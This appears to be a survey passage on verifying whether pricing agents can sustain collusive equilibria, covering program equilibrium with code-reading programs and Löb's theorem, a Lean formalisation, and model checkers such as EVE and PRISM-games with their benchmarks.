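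Syrgkanis and Tardos prove a theorem for auctions held one after another, in which bidders can react to earlier results. It assumes that a bidder who wins several items benefits only from the best of them. Such a bidder can deviate in the one auction that matters to it and then stop bidding, so later punishments cannot hurt it. This argument does not carry over to two shops that compete every day, because each always has future profits that its rival can threaten.

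## Machine-checked proofs about programs that read each other

So far, sellers have reacted only to prices their rivals have already charged. Software allows another kind of reaction, because one program can read another's code before either acts. Collusion can then be an equilibrium even in a market that opens only once, where no later punishment is possible.

### Submitting programs instead of prices

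Suppose the two sellers meet only once. Each submits a program that receives the text of the other's program and outputs a price. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which sellers choose programs instead of prices. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term and studied this program, restated here in terms of prices: "If the other program is identical to mine, charge High; otherwise charge Low."

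If both sellers submit this program, the texts match and each seller earns 6. A seller who submits anything else faces a Low price and earns at most 3. High prices are therefore an equilibrium outcome, although without code-reading the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is for both sellers to charge Low. Two programs that always charge Low are still an equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a one-shot version of the folk theorem. For any number of players, a program equilibrium can support any combination of independently randomised actions that gives every player at least its minimax value. The players don't need to be patient, because they play the game only once. Shops already use something similar but cruder when they promise to match any competitor's price. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that these promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy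 for every seller.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares texts, so adding a comment to one copy makes both charge Low. A seller could instead run the rival's program to see what it does, but two programs that run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids this by charging High outright with a small probability ε and otherwise running the rival's program and copying the result. Between two sellers, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three sellers, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε their number can grow without limit.

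### Programs that look for proofs

A program can also try to prove what its rival will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduces one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In the pricing game, DupocBot checks every text of up to k characters for a proof that its rival will charge High against it. If it finds one, it charges High, and otherwise it charges Low. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never charges High against a rival that charges Low.

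When two copies meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each waits for a proof about the other and it seems that neither search can succeed. When Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent predicted that both copies would defect.

Let P be the statement "both copies charge High", and write □P for "P has a proof". The programs' code implies □P → P, because if a short enough proof of P exists, both searches find it and both programs charge High. This alone doesn't establish that such a proof exists, but by Löb's theorem (1955), any system of arithmetic that can prove □P → P can also prove P.

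The theorem's proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then P." Such sentences exist because arithmetic can represent sentences and proofs as numbers, and so can express claims about them.

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then "□Ψ → P" has one too, because that is what Ψ means.
2. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, which the system can reproduce. So if Ψ has a proof, the statement □Ψ also has one.
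3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P.
4. The programs' code guarantees that P is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, P is true.
5. The last sentence of step 4 is Ψ itself, so steps 1 to 4 have proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, step 4 gives P. Both copies charge High.

The system can carry out all six steps itself, so it contains a proof of P for the programs to find. That proof must also fit within k characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that it does for large k. The proof has to mention k, but writing k takes only about log k characters, so the proof grows far more slowly than the limit.

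Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium, because a seller who switches to another program can earn 8 only if DupocBot charges High while the other program charges Low, and DupocBot never does that.

The programs don't have to be copies. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave the argument for two different implementations, with no limit on proof length. Suppose each program charges High if there is a proof that the other does. Then a proof that both charge High would make both do so, and Löb's theorem applies again. Critch extended this to a broad class of programs with limited proof searches.

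Critch and colleagues also define a mirror image, CupodBot, which charges High unless it finds a proof that its rival will charge Low. By the same theorem, two copies of CupodBot find a proof that both will charge Low, and so both do. CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot, so a verifier who judged the two programs by their apparent friendliness would get both cases wrong.

### What Lean has checked

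Experts make mistakes about such programs too. One program in the 2022 paper defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, Critch and colleagues asked what it does against an opponent that always cooperates, and they answered that it cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it defects against everyone when k is large. If the program defects, the statement it tries to prove is true, because "I cooperate" is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem supplies that proof.

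Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which the 2022 paper had left open. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, which suggests an argument from symmetry. Critch and colleagues had explained that this argument fails in general because exchanging the two words in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues therefore use a proof system in which exchanging the symbols for the two actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The system consists of standard arithmetic, the two symbols, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which.

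In this system, a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never charges High when its opponent charges Low, so it must charge Low while CupodBot charges High. In the pricing game, DupocBot would earn 8 and CupodBot 1. This result holds for every k, but only for proof systems with the required symmetry.

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of this in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks their work, but they do have to trust ten definitions that fix what the theorems mean. More than half of the lines prove step 2 of the Löb argument with explicit limits on length: if a statement has a proof of length ℓ, then the fact that it has such a proof can itself be proved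 in length at most polynomial in ℓ.

Twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and Lean confirms the outcome of 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question about proof length. The difficulty arises when one program charges High only because its search has failed, and its rival has to prove that failure within its own limit of k symbols.

Such proofs don't always fit within the length limit. Consider a program that charges High if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that it charges Low, and otherwise charges Low. If it found such a proof, it would charge High, so the proof would be of something false. The search therefore fails and the program charges Low, but no proof within k symbols can show this.

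One of the nine open pairings sets DupocBot against a program that charges Low if it can prove that its rival is exactly CupodBot, and High otherwise. That program charges High against DupocBot because its search for a proof fails. DupocBot charges High in return only if a proof of this failure fits within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would settle whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. As far as they know, that question is open. Even the simplest claim about collusion, that two given programs never both charge High, can therefore remain unsettled for programs a few lines long. Running the programs would give the answer for any particular k, because the searches are finite, but for large k they take far too long.

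### Partial transparency

Rivals rarely see each other's full code. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, each program instead receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. A transparency map determines which belief each opponent produces. If the map gives the same belief for every opponent, the belief carries no information about the opponent and the game reduces to the original one. If the map always identifies the opponent, the result is ordinary program equilibrium.

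One of their theorems gives a condition under which transparency makes no difference. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player likes. Then, if players do not randomise over programs, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game. In the one-shot pricing game, the only such outcome is that both sellers choose Low. A verifier could therefore rule out these collusive equilibria by examining what each seller can observe, without analysing every possible program.

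For the cases between these extremes, they ran experiments on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Players choose among eight programs:

- one that always cooperates and one that always defects;
- four that simulate the opponent against other programs;
- DupocBot and CupodBot.

The experiments vary two quantities. The transparency level t is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, that uncertainty is 3 bits, so at t = 0.5 a signal removes 1.5 bits on average. The caution level α is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. "Behavioural" signals make programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and "syntactic" signals do the same for programs with similar code.

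At full transparency, the game has equilibria in which mutual cooperation occurs with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. To see which equilibria might arise, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation.

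With less transparency, full cooperation appeared abruptly. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium resulted in mutual defection at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
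|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above each threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium both above and below the thresholds, so the thresholds mark where cooperation becomes possible and where these particular dynamics select it.

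Two pairings among the eight programs depend on the open question about proof length, and these results assume that the necessary proofs do not fit. If they do fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation at full transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At high caution levels, cooperative equilibria also exist at some low levels of transparency but not at the levels just above them, so more transparency does not always mean more cooperation in this model.

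### When the means of verification help the sellers

In the one-shot pricing game, the claim "no equilibrium is collusive" is true if sellers choose prices and false if they choose programs that read each other, even though the payoffs and available prices are the same. Agents' ability to verify each other can therefore create the equilibria that a verifier wants to exclude.

Letting sellers' programs read each other's code adds little in a market that runs every day, since patient sellers can already sustain High prices by threatening later punishment. It matters more where a verifier had a good argument that sellers would not collude, as in a single auction or a market with a known final round. The argument that sellers must choose Low in the last round fails if their programs can make High prices conditional on each other's code.

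Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, say that submitted programs have the advantage that regulators can audit them and theorem provers can check them. This is right, but it only justifies showing the code to the auditor. If a regulator publishes every seller's code, or a certificate of how it responds to rivals, this may give rivals the information that makes High prices stable.

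The same mechanism can support cooperation that everyone wants. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open private resources, such as disk space, to public use. Both gain if both share, and reading each other's programs lets them agree without a court or a long relationship. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use inspections in the same way. They value DupocBot because it rewards partners whose cooperation is easy to verify and is not open to exploitation itself. The mathematics does not distinguish this kind of cooperation from a cartel, because the cartel's buyers are not players in the game.

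How far these results apply to real software is uncertain. Searching for a proof by checking texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length, and Critch and colleagues left open whether two DupocBots could finish on an ordinary computer. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so fragile in a 2013 tournament of real programs that the top programs ignored their opponents' code.

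Language models can read code with less effort than a formal proof takes, but with less certainty. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was right 88 per cent of the time with class names hidden and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled.

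Accuracy of that order could be enough to sustain an equilibrium. Suppose each seller charges High if it judges that its rival follows this same rule, and each judgement is correct with probability q. Two such sellers earn 3 + 3q each on average. A seller who switches to always charging Low earns 3 + 5(1 − q) on average, so the arrangement is an equilibrium when q is at least 0.625. This calculation assumes the same error rate for every program a seller might submit. A seller trying to profit by deviating would choose the program that its rival misjudges most often, so average accuracy on a test set overstates how stable the arrangement is.

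There is even less evidence about which equilibrium agents reach. Replicator dynamics only change the proportions of programs already present, so the results depend on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each defect against one specific opponent, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning agents that could see each other's policies did not converge to cooperation.

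A prisoner's dilemma also has only two actions, whereas a shop chooses among many prices. Critch and colleagues could not yet say how to build a program with limited proof search that aims for the best of three outcomes and falls back on the second best. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to increase cooperation among frontier language models too, but their experiments did not include any.

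## Tools for agents with temporal-logic goals

The Lean proofs about programs that read each other needed a separate argument for almost every pairing. When each agent's goal is an LTL formula, software can decide E-Nash and A-Nash questions automatically, though so far only for small models.

### How EVE works

The best-documented tool is the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE), which Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) describe in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*. The user describes the agents, gives each an LTL goal, and writes an LTL claim to check. EVE reports whether the claim holds in some or in all Nash equilibria. If it does not hold in all of them, EVE can also construct equilibrium strategies that violate it.

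Each agent is a module that controls some true-or-false variables. Its options are guarded commands, each with a condition (the guard) and an action. When the guard is true, the agent may choose the action. Seller 1 in the pricing game controls the variable high₁ and has two commands, where the prime marks the value in the next round:

- true ⇝ high₁′ := true
- true ⇝ high₁′ := false

Both guards are always true, so the seller can set either price at any time. If the first guard were high₁ instead, the seller could never raise its price.

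EVE then applies the punishment method for LTL goals. For each possible set of losers, it deletes everything that would let a loser escape punishment and searches the rest for a suitable run. The automata that track the agents' progress turn every goal into a parity condition on the states. EVE can therefore find where the others can punish a loser by solving a parity game in which the others choose their actions first and the loser responds. Whether a run satisfies a parity condition does not depend on any finite beginning of the run, so the punishers only have to remember who deviated.

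### The pricing game by hand

Suppose seller 1 wants to undercut seller 2 at least once, F(low₁ ∧ high₂), and seller 2 wants this never to happen, G ¬(low₁ ∧ high₂). To check whether φ = G ¬(high₁ ∧ high₂) holds in every equilibrium, EVE looks for an equilibrium that satisfies its negation, F(high₁ ∧ high₂). To track both goals, the states need one extra bit, u, which switches on when seller 1 first undercuts seller 2 and stays on. EVE has four possible sets of losers to try.

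- **Nobody loses.** The two goals contradict each other, so no run satisfies both.
- **Only seller 1 loses.** While u is off, seller 2 can stop seller 1 by always charging Low. But if seller 2 ever charges High, seller 1 can charge Low in that round and switch u on. EVE therefore deletes every joint action in which seller 2 charges High, and no remaining run has both prices High.
- **Only seller 2 loses.** Seller 1 can make seller 2 fail only if u is already on, because seller 2 can always protect itself by charging Low. At the start u is off, so no run remains.
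- **Both lose.** The starting state again fails the test for seller 2.

No equilibrium contains a round with both prices High, so EVE returns "yes". The answer isn't vacuous, because there is an equilibrium in which both sellers charge Low forever and seller 1 loses.

Suppose seller 2 also wants to undercut its rival at least once. When neither seller loses, EVE deletes nothing and can find a run in which both charge High, then seller 1 undercuts, then seller 2 undercuts, and then both charge Low forever. Both sellers achieve their goals, so neither has a reason to deviate, and the A-Nash claim fails. The round in which both charge High doesn't help either seller achieve its goal. An agent with a yes-or-no goal is indifferent between all the runs that achieve it, so EVE can report collusion that no seller has a reason to want.

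### Benchmarks against PRALINE and MCMAS

Two older tools can also look for equilibria. PRALINE builds a two-player "suspect game" that one player can win exactly when a given run is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. It accepts simpler goals than LTL, such as reaching a state infinitely often. MCMAS-SLK, an extension of the model checker MCMAS, accepts Strategy Logic, including the formula for the existence of a Nash equilibrium, but it considers only memoryless strategies.

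Gutierrez and colleagues compared the three tools on two models. In the gossip model, servers with copies of the same data switch between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each wants to exchange updates infinitely often. The A-Nash claim is that at least one server serves clients infinitely often. In the replica control model, agents take turns asking to use a shared data item and the others vote on each request. Each agent wants access infinitely often, and the claim is that every agent gets it. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

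| Model | Agents | States | EVE: A-Nash | EVE: does an equilibrium exist? | PRALINE: same question | MCMAS: same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 761 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 336 | 17 | 255 | Timed out |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | Timed out | 203 | 5,156 | Timed out |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | Timed out | 4,697 | Timed out | Timed out |
| Replica control | 5 | 6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1,729 |
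| Replica control | 7 | 8 | 102 | 33 | 2,160 | Timed out |
| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 747 | 167 | Timed out | Timed out |

EVE's lead is larger on A-Nash. With four gossip servers it took 1.4 seconds, against 549 for PRALINE and 3,273 for MCMAS. But this comparison favours EVE, because the other two tools can't check A-Nash directly, so the researchers had to add two agents to the game, each controlling one bit. To test whether some equilibrium satisfies a formula ψ, one new agent is given the goal "ψ, or the bits match" and the other "ψ, or the bits differ". If ψ holds, both achieve their goals, and if it doesn't, they are playing a matching game that has no equilibrium. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one that satisfies ψ. A-Nash for φ is the case ψ = ¬φ, with the answer reversed.

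Testing whether an equilibrium exists gives a fairer comparison, although EVE's developers chose the models and the tools search different sets of strategies. EVE still needed 78 minutes to answer this question for a model with 256 states. Most of the work is translating the goals and the model into a parity game, and Gutierrez and colleagues report that EVE is much faster once that game exists. EVE also assumes that agents see everything and don't randomise, and its models have no chance moves.

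### Tools for what coalitions can force

Tools can handle much larger models when they check only what a coalition can guarantee. In October 2025, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) presented *ATL\*AS*, the first model checker built for the full logic ATL\*. To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, it translates ψ into a parity automaton, combines the automaton with the model, and solves a single parity game between the coalition C and the other agents. It stores sets of states in compact data structures instead of listing the states one by one.

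A test compared the new tool with MCMAS-SL[1G], another extension of MCMAS, which handles a part of Strategy Logic that includes ATL\*. The test checked whether each process competing for a shared resource can make sure it never waits forever. With two processes, the older MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster, taking 0.15 seconds against the new tool's 0.94. With six processes and 257 states, MCMAS-SL[1G] took about 17 hours, while the new tool took 21 seconds.

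ATL\*AS has a second method, for systems whose runs all end, that replaces the parity game with a simpler one. This method finished in under an hour and a half on a model of a counter with more than three million states. Formula length limits the tool more than model size does. In a test with increasingly long formulas, the programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources at 19 nested conditions.

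Security problems suit this kind of check because a defender wants a guarantee against every possible attack. In one model, an attacker targets five servers and two defenders share a budget. The tool found the smallest budget that lets the defenders prevent a server from still being compromised after ten steps. That budget was 10 under one rule for judging suspicious activity and 14 under two others.

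EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS-SLK can check claims about Nash equilibria, but ATL\*AS can't. ATL\*AS could check claims about the core for agents with yes-or-no goals, since ATL\* can express those claims.

In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) also study what coalitions can force, but in systems whose probabilities are known only approximately. In their example, two companies share a river. If one treats its wastewater and the other doesn't, water of normal quality improves or worsens with probability 1/2 each. A regulator would have to estimate these probabilities from data. Robust verification checks whether a coalition has a strategy that works for every set of probabilities within ε of the estimates.

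Berthon and colleagues show that, for deterministic strategies with bounded memory, this problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver. Σ₂ᴾ lies between NP and PSPACE. The researchers consider it too early to implement robust methods for multi-agent systems, so there is no tool to benchmark yet.

### Equivalent models with different equilibria

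Model checkers save time by replacing a model with a smaller equivalent one. The usual test of equivalence is bisimulation, which pairs the states of two models so that paired states have the same labels and every joint action leads from paired states to paired states. If the starting states are paired, the models are bisimilar and satisfy the same LTL formulas. A tool can therefore merge states that have the same labels and the same possible futures.

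This can change the answer to a question about equilibria. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) gives a three-player counterexample. Player 1 wants p to become true at some point, player 2 wants the same for q, and player 3 wants neither to happen.

If players 1 and 2 both choose action a in the first round, p and q stay false forever. If player 1 alone switches to b, the game moves to a state s, and if player 2 alone switches, the game moves to a different state, s′. In either state, player 3 can block player 1 or player 2, but the other can still win by choosing the right action.

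This game has an equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 both choose a, and player 3 plans to block player 1 in s and player 2 in s′. Whoever deviates gets blocked, so nobody gains by deviating.

But s and s′ have the same labels and the same futures, so a tool that simplifies the model will merge them. If strategies can depend only on the states visited so far, which is the usual definition in computer science, player 3 needs a single plan for the merged state. If that plan blocks player 1, player 2 gains by deviating in the first round, and vice versa.

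Runs that pass through the merged state are not equilibria either. If player 1 or 2 wins there, player 3 could have prevented it with a different action. If neither wins, the unblocked player could have won with a different action. The merged game therefore has no equilibrium, so every E-Nash claim about it is false and every A-Nash claim is vacuously true. One of these A-Nash claims, "p eventually becomes true in every equilibrium", was false before the merger.

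Changing the solution concept doesn't help: Gutierrez and colleagues note that subgame-perfect equilibria, and strong equilibria, which also rule out joint deviations, have the same problem. Changing the definition of a strategy does. They prove that bisimilar games have matching equilibria under any of three definitions:

- Strategies depend on all past actions. Player 3 then knows who deviated even after the merger, and both games have an equilibrium.
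- Strategies depend only on the labels of past states. Player 3 then can't tell s from s′ even in the original model, and neither game has an equilibrium.
- Strategies depend on past states but must treat bisimilar histories alike, which also leaves both games without an equilibrium.

The right definition depends on what the agents can observe. The first suits a market where every firm can see which firm cut its price, and the second suits one where firms see only a published average. For two players with temporal-logic goals, merging is safe even under the usual definition, so a verifier can use it to simplify a model with two sellers, but it may not be safe with three.

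EVE uses the first definition, while PRALINE and MCMAS use strategies that depend on states. When EVE's developers ran all three tools on versions of the merged game, EVE found an equilibrium at every size they reported, from 5 to 50 states. PRALINE found none, and neither did MCMAS before it began to time out at 17 states. MCMAS's strategies also have no memory, so it found no equilibrium on a 12-state version of the unmerged game, where the other two tools found one.

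### Changing the game after a bad verdict

If a claim about a game's equilibria fails, an outside party may be able to make it true by adding rewards to the game. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2023) call this equilibrium design in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their agents maximise long-run average payoffs. The outside party, called the principal, knows the whole game and can add whole-number rewards to any agent's payoff in any state, up to a total budget. In the weak version of the problem, the required property must hold in some equilibrium of the modified game. In the strong version, it must hold in every equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium must exist, so the principal can't succeed by eliminating them all.

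If the requirement is an LTL formula, both versions are PSPACE-complete. If it is a GR(1) formula, the weak version is NP-complete and the strong version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The weak version is in the same complexity class as E-Nash for these agents because an algorithm can guess the rewards together with the rest of the certificate. The strong version is harder for GR(1) because the algorithm has to guess the rewards and then rule out every equilibrium that violates the requirement.

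In the paper's example, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each has two equally short routes, and in some equilibria they keep meeting in the same middle square. Each robot's average reward is 1/2 per move. If the principal adds a reward of 1 to two of a robot's moves, its average rises to 1 on one route and stays below 1 on the other. When the principal rewards the robots for different routes, they don't keep meeting in any equilibrium.

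For the pricing game, the requirement φ needs a small change. No finite number of rounds affects average payoffs, so the sellers could add one round of High prices to the start of any equilibrium, and no subsidy could make φ hold in every equilibrium. The principal can instead require F G ¬(high₁ ∧ high₂), which means that from some round on, the sellers never both charge High.

A subsidy of 5 to seller 1 whenever both prices are Low is enough. Seller 1 then earns 8 from a Low price whatever its rival does, and it can never earn more than 8 in a round. It must therefore average 8 in every equilibrium, so it eventually stops charging High. Strategies in this framework have finite memory, so it can't keep charging High at ever longer intervals. Seller 2's best response is then to charge Low as well.

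No smaller budget works. With 3 or less, neither seller can secure more than 6 alone, so both charging High forever is still an equilibrium. With 4, the principal can raise what one seller can secure to 7, but only by spending all of it on that seller when both prices are Low. Suppose this is seller 1. The sellers can then alternate between a round where both charge High and a round where only seller 2 does. Seller 1 averages 7 and seller 2 averages 3.5, and neither can do better alone if the other would respond by charging Low forever.

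Each reward counts once against the budget, however often the principal pays it, so the principal pays the 5 every round for as long as both prices stay Low. But the subsidy also works on sellers who discount the future. Any High price would lower seller 1's total, so both sellers charge Low from the first round at every δ.

The paper allows rewards but not fines. Fining each seller more than 3 whenever both charge High would eliminate the equilibrium in which both always charge High. But no such fine, however large, satisfies the strong version, because patient sellers could take turns charging High, averaging 4.5 each, and charge High together so rarely that the fine hardly affects their averages.

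## Probabilistic model checking of games with PRISM-games

In EVE, nothing happens by chance and each agent either achieves its goal or fails. PRISM-games, an extension of the model checker PRISM, allows random events and lets agents maximise an expected profit or a probability of success. But it looks for only one equilibrium of a game, the one with the highest total payoff. For two sellers, a low total does not rule out a collusive equilibrium, even in the original pricing game, although the equilibrium with the highest total would be the most collusive.

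### The model and the queries

PRISM-games works on concurrent stochastic games, in which the players' simultaneous actions determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward structure assigns numbers to states and joint actions, such as a profit for each pair of prices. Strategies can depend on the whole history and randomise.

Earlier versions of PRISM-games required players to take turns. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, added simultaneous moves and found that they can change the results. In one of their models, an investor faces a rival investor and a market that can bar it from investing for a month, and both opponents try to keep its profit down. If the players take turns, the investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 over three months. With simultaneous moves, it can guarantee about 4.33 by randomising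 when it invests, because its opponents cannot react to a decision they have not seen. In another example, a turn-based model understates how many services a customer can obtain without paying, because it leaves out the possibility that the customer approaches several providers at once, before they can warn each other.

Users write queries in rPATL, a logic that adds probabilities and rewards to ATL. Suppose two robots cross a grid, each heading for its own goal. A zero-sum query about them is

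⟨⟨robot₁⟩⟩ P max=? [ ¬crash U≤10 goal₁ ].

The query returns the highest probability robot 1 can guarantee of reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing first, whatever robot 2 does. It is zero-sum because the tool treats robot 2 as an opponent trying to minimize that probability.

An equilibrium query gives each robot its own objective:

⟨⟨robot₁ : robot₂⟩⟩ max≥2 ( P[ F goal₁ ] + P[ ¬crash U≤10 goal₂ ] ).

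This property holds if two probabilities add up to at least 2 in the equilibrium that maximizes their sum: the probability that robot 1 ever reaches its goal, and the probability that robot 2 reaches its own goal within ten steps without crashing. Neither probability can exceed 1, so the property holds only if both robots are certain to succeed.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the equilibrium with the highest total a social-welfare equilibrium, and they require it to be subgame-perfect. Each side of the colon can also be a coalition of several players, which the tool treats as a single player. An equilibrium between coalitions therefore does not show that any member would stay in its coalition.

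### One small game for each state

Another example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in which two users share a wireless channel, shows how the algorithm works. Each user has enough energy for one transmission. A user who transmits alone succeeds, but if both transmit at once, each succeeds with probability q. Suppose there are two time slots, and each user wants to maximise its own chance of success.

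The algorithm starts with the last slot. If both users still have energy, each does better by transmitting whatever the other does, so each succeeds with probability q. The algorithm then moves back to the first slot and uses the values it has just computed to fill in a table of payoffs:

| | User 2: transmit | User 2: wait |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: transmit** | q, q | 1, 1 |
| **User 1: wait** | 1, 1 | q, q |

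If one user transmits and the other waits, the one that waits has the last slot to itself, so both succeed. The table has three equilibria. In two of them, one user transmits while the other waits, for a total of 2. In the third, each user transmits or waits with equal probability, for a total of 1 + q. The tool selects an equilibrium with a total of 2. When several equilibria share the highest total, it selects the one that is best for player 1.

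In a larger game, the algorithm builds such a table for every state at every step. For a query with a fixed number of steps, this backward calculation involves no approximation. Zero-sum queries follow the same procedure, but each table has a single value, which a linear program finds. Equilibrium queries take more work because a table can have many equilibria. The tool passes the equilibrium conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. The solver finds equilibria one at a time until none remain, and the tool then compares their totals.

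Once one player's result can no longer change, for instance because its robot has arrived, the tool models that player as helping the other. But that player is indifferent and could equally carry out a threat, so the tool leaves out equilibria that rely on such threats.

For queries without a step limit, the tool uses value iteration. It computes the values for a game of one round, then two rounds, and so on, until adding another round barely changes them. The result is approximate, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that a small change from one round to the next does not guarantee a small error.

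### Why the game has to end

Value iteration may never converge if the players can postpone the outcome forever. In a counterexample from the same paper, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. The player who stops wins with probability 1/4 and the other wins with probability 3/4, so each wants the other to stop.

With one turn left, the player to move stops and gets 1/4. With two turns left, the player to move passes and gets 3/4, because the other player then has to stop. With three turns left, the player to move gets 1/4 again, whether it stops or passes. The computed values alternate forever. The two players' values always add up to 1, so the tool's convergence test, which compares totals, would not detect the alternation.

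For equilibrium queries without a step limit, the tool therefore requires that every player's result is eventually settled with probability 1, whatever the players do. The pricing game meets this condition if the market closes after each round with probability 1 − δ. Even under this condition, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with payoffs inside given bounds is undecidable in general. The tool avoids this problem by constructing one equilibrium without searching through the rest.

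### What the tool can handle

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested PRISM-games on eight kinds of system. The table gives some of their largest runs. The times exclude building the model.

| Case study | Players | States | Type of query | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid | 2 | 65,026 | Zero-sum | 104 |
| Robots, 16 × 16 grid | 2 | 65,026 | Equilibrium | 3,284 |
| Investors, 48 months | 3 | 1,972,773 | Zero-sum | 3,165 |
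| Investors, 18 months | 2 | 467,497 | Equilibrium | 4,358 |
| Customer and service providers | 7 | 714,849 | Zero-sum | 6,805 |
| Aloha network protocol | 3 | 3,334,681 | Zero-sum | 4,150 |
| Aloha network protocol | 3 | 3,334,681 | Equilibrium | 2,850 |

These models are thousands of times larger than the ones EVE could handle, but the Aloha figures overstate the tool's capacity because each side has only one possible action in most states of that model. When players had real choices in almost every state, the tool could answer equilibrium queries within two hours only for models with up to tens of thousands of states. For zero-sum queries, the limit was hundreds of thousands.

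The number of actions is a tighter limit than the number of states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the search for equilibria in single payoff tables. One table with 12 actions per player had 523,251 equilibria. The faster of two SMT solvers took 6,368 seconds to find them all, and the other reached the two-hour time limit. Another table, with 16 actions per player, had only 103 equilibria but still took 765 seconds. A model of two shops that each choose from 16 prices could need a calculation like this for every state in every round of value iteration. In the equilibrium case studies, neither side had more than four actions.

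The robot example shows what an equilibrium query can add to a zero-sum one. Two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and swap places, and obstacles sometimes push them off course. On a 5 × 5 grid, one robot can guarantee its own safe arrival with a probability of at most about 0.91, since the other might try to hit it. In the equilibrium the tool finds, both arrive safely with probability 1.

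For queries without a step limit, the researchers also computed how much a player could gain by deviating from the strategies the tool returned. The gain was zero in every case study, so the strategies were equilibria. This check does not rule out another equilibrium with a higher total.

### More than two sides, and correlated equilibria

The same group soon extended the method to more than two coalitions. With two players, the equilibrium conditions are linear once the solver has chosen a set of actions to try for each player. With three, the conditions multiply unknown probabilities together, so the problem is nonlinear. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes the algorithms for this case as computationally expensive and presents a method that avoids them.

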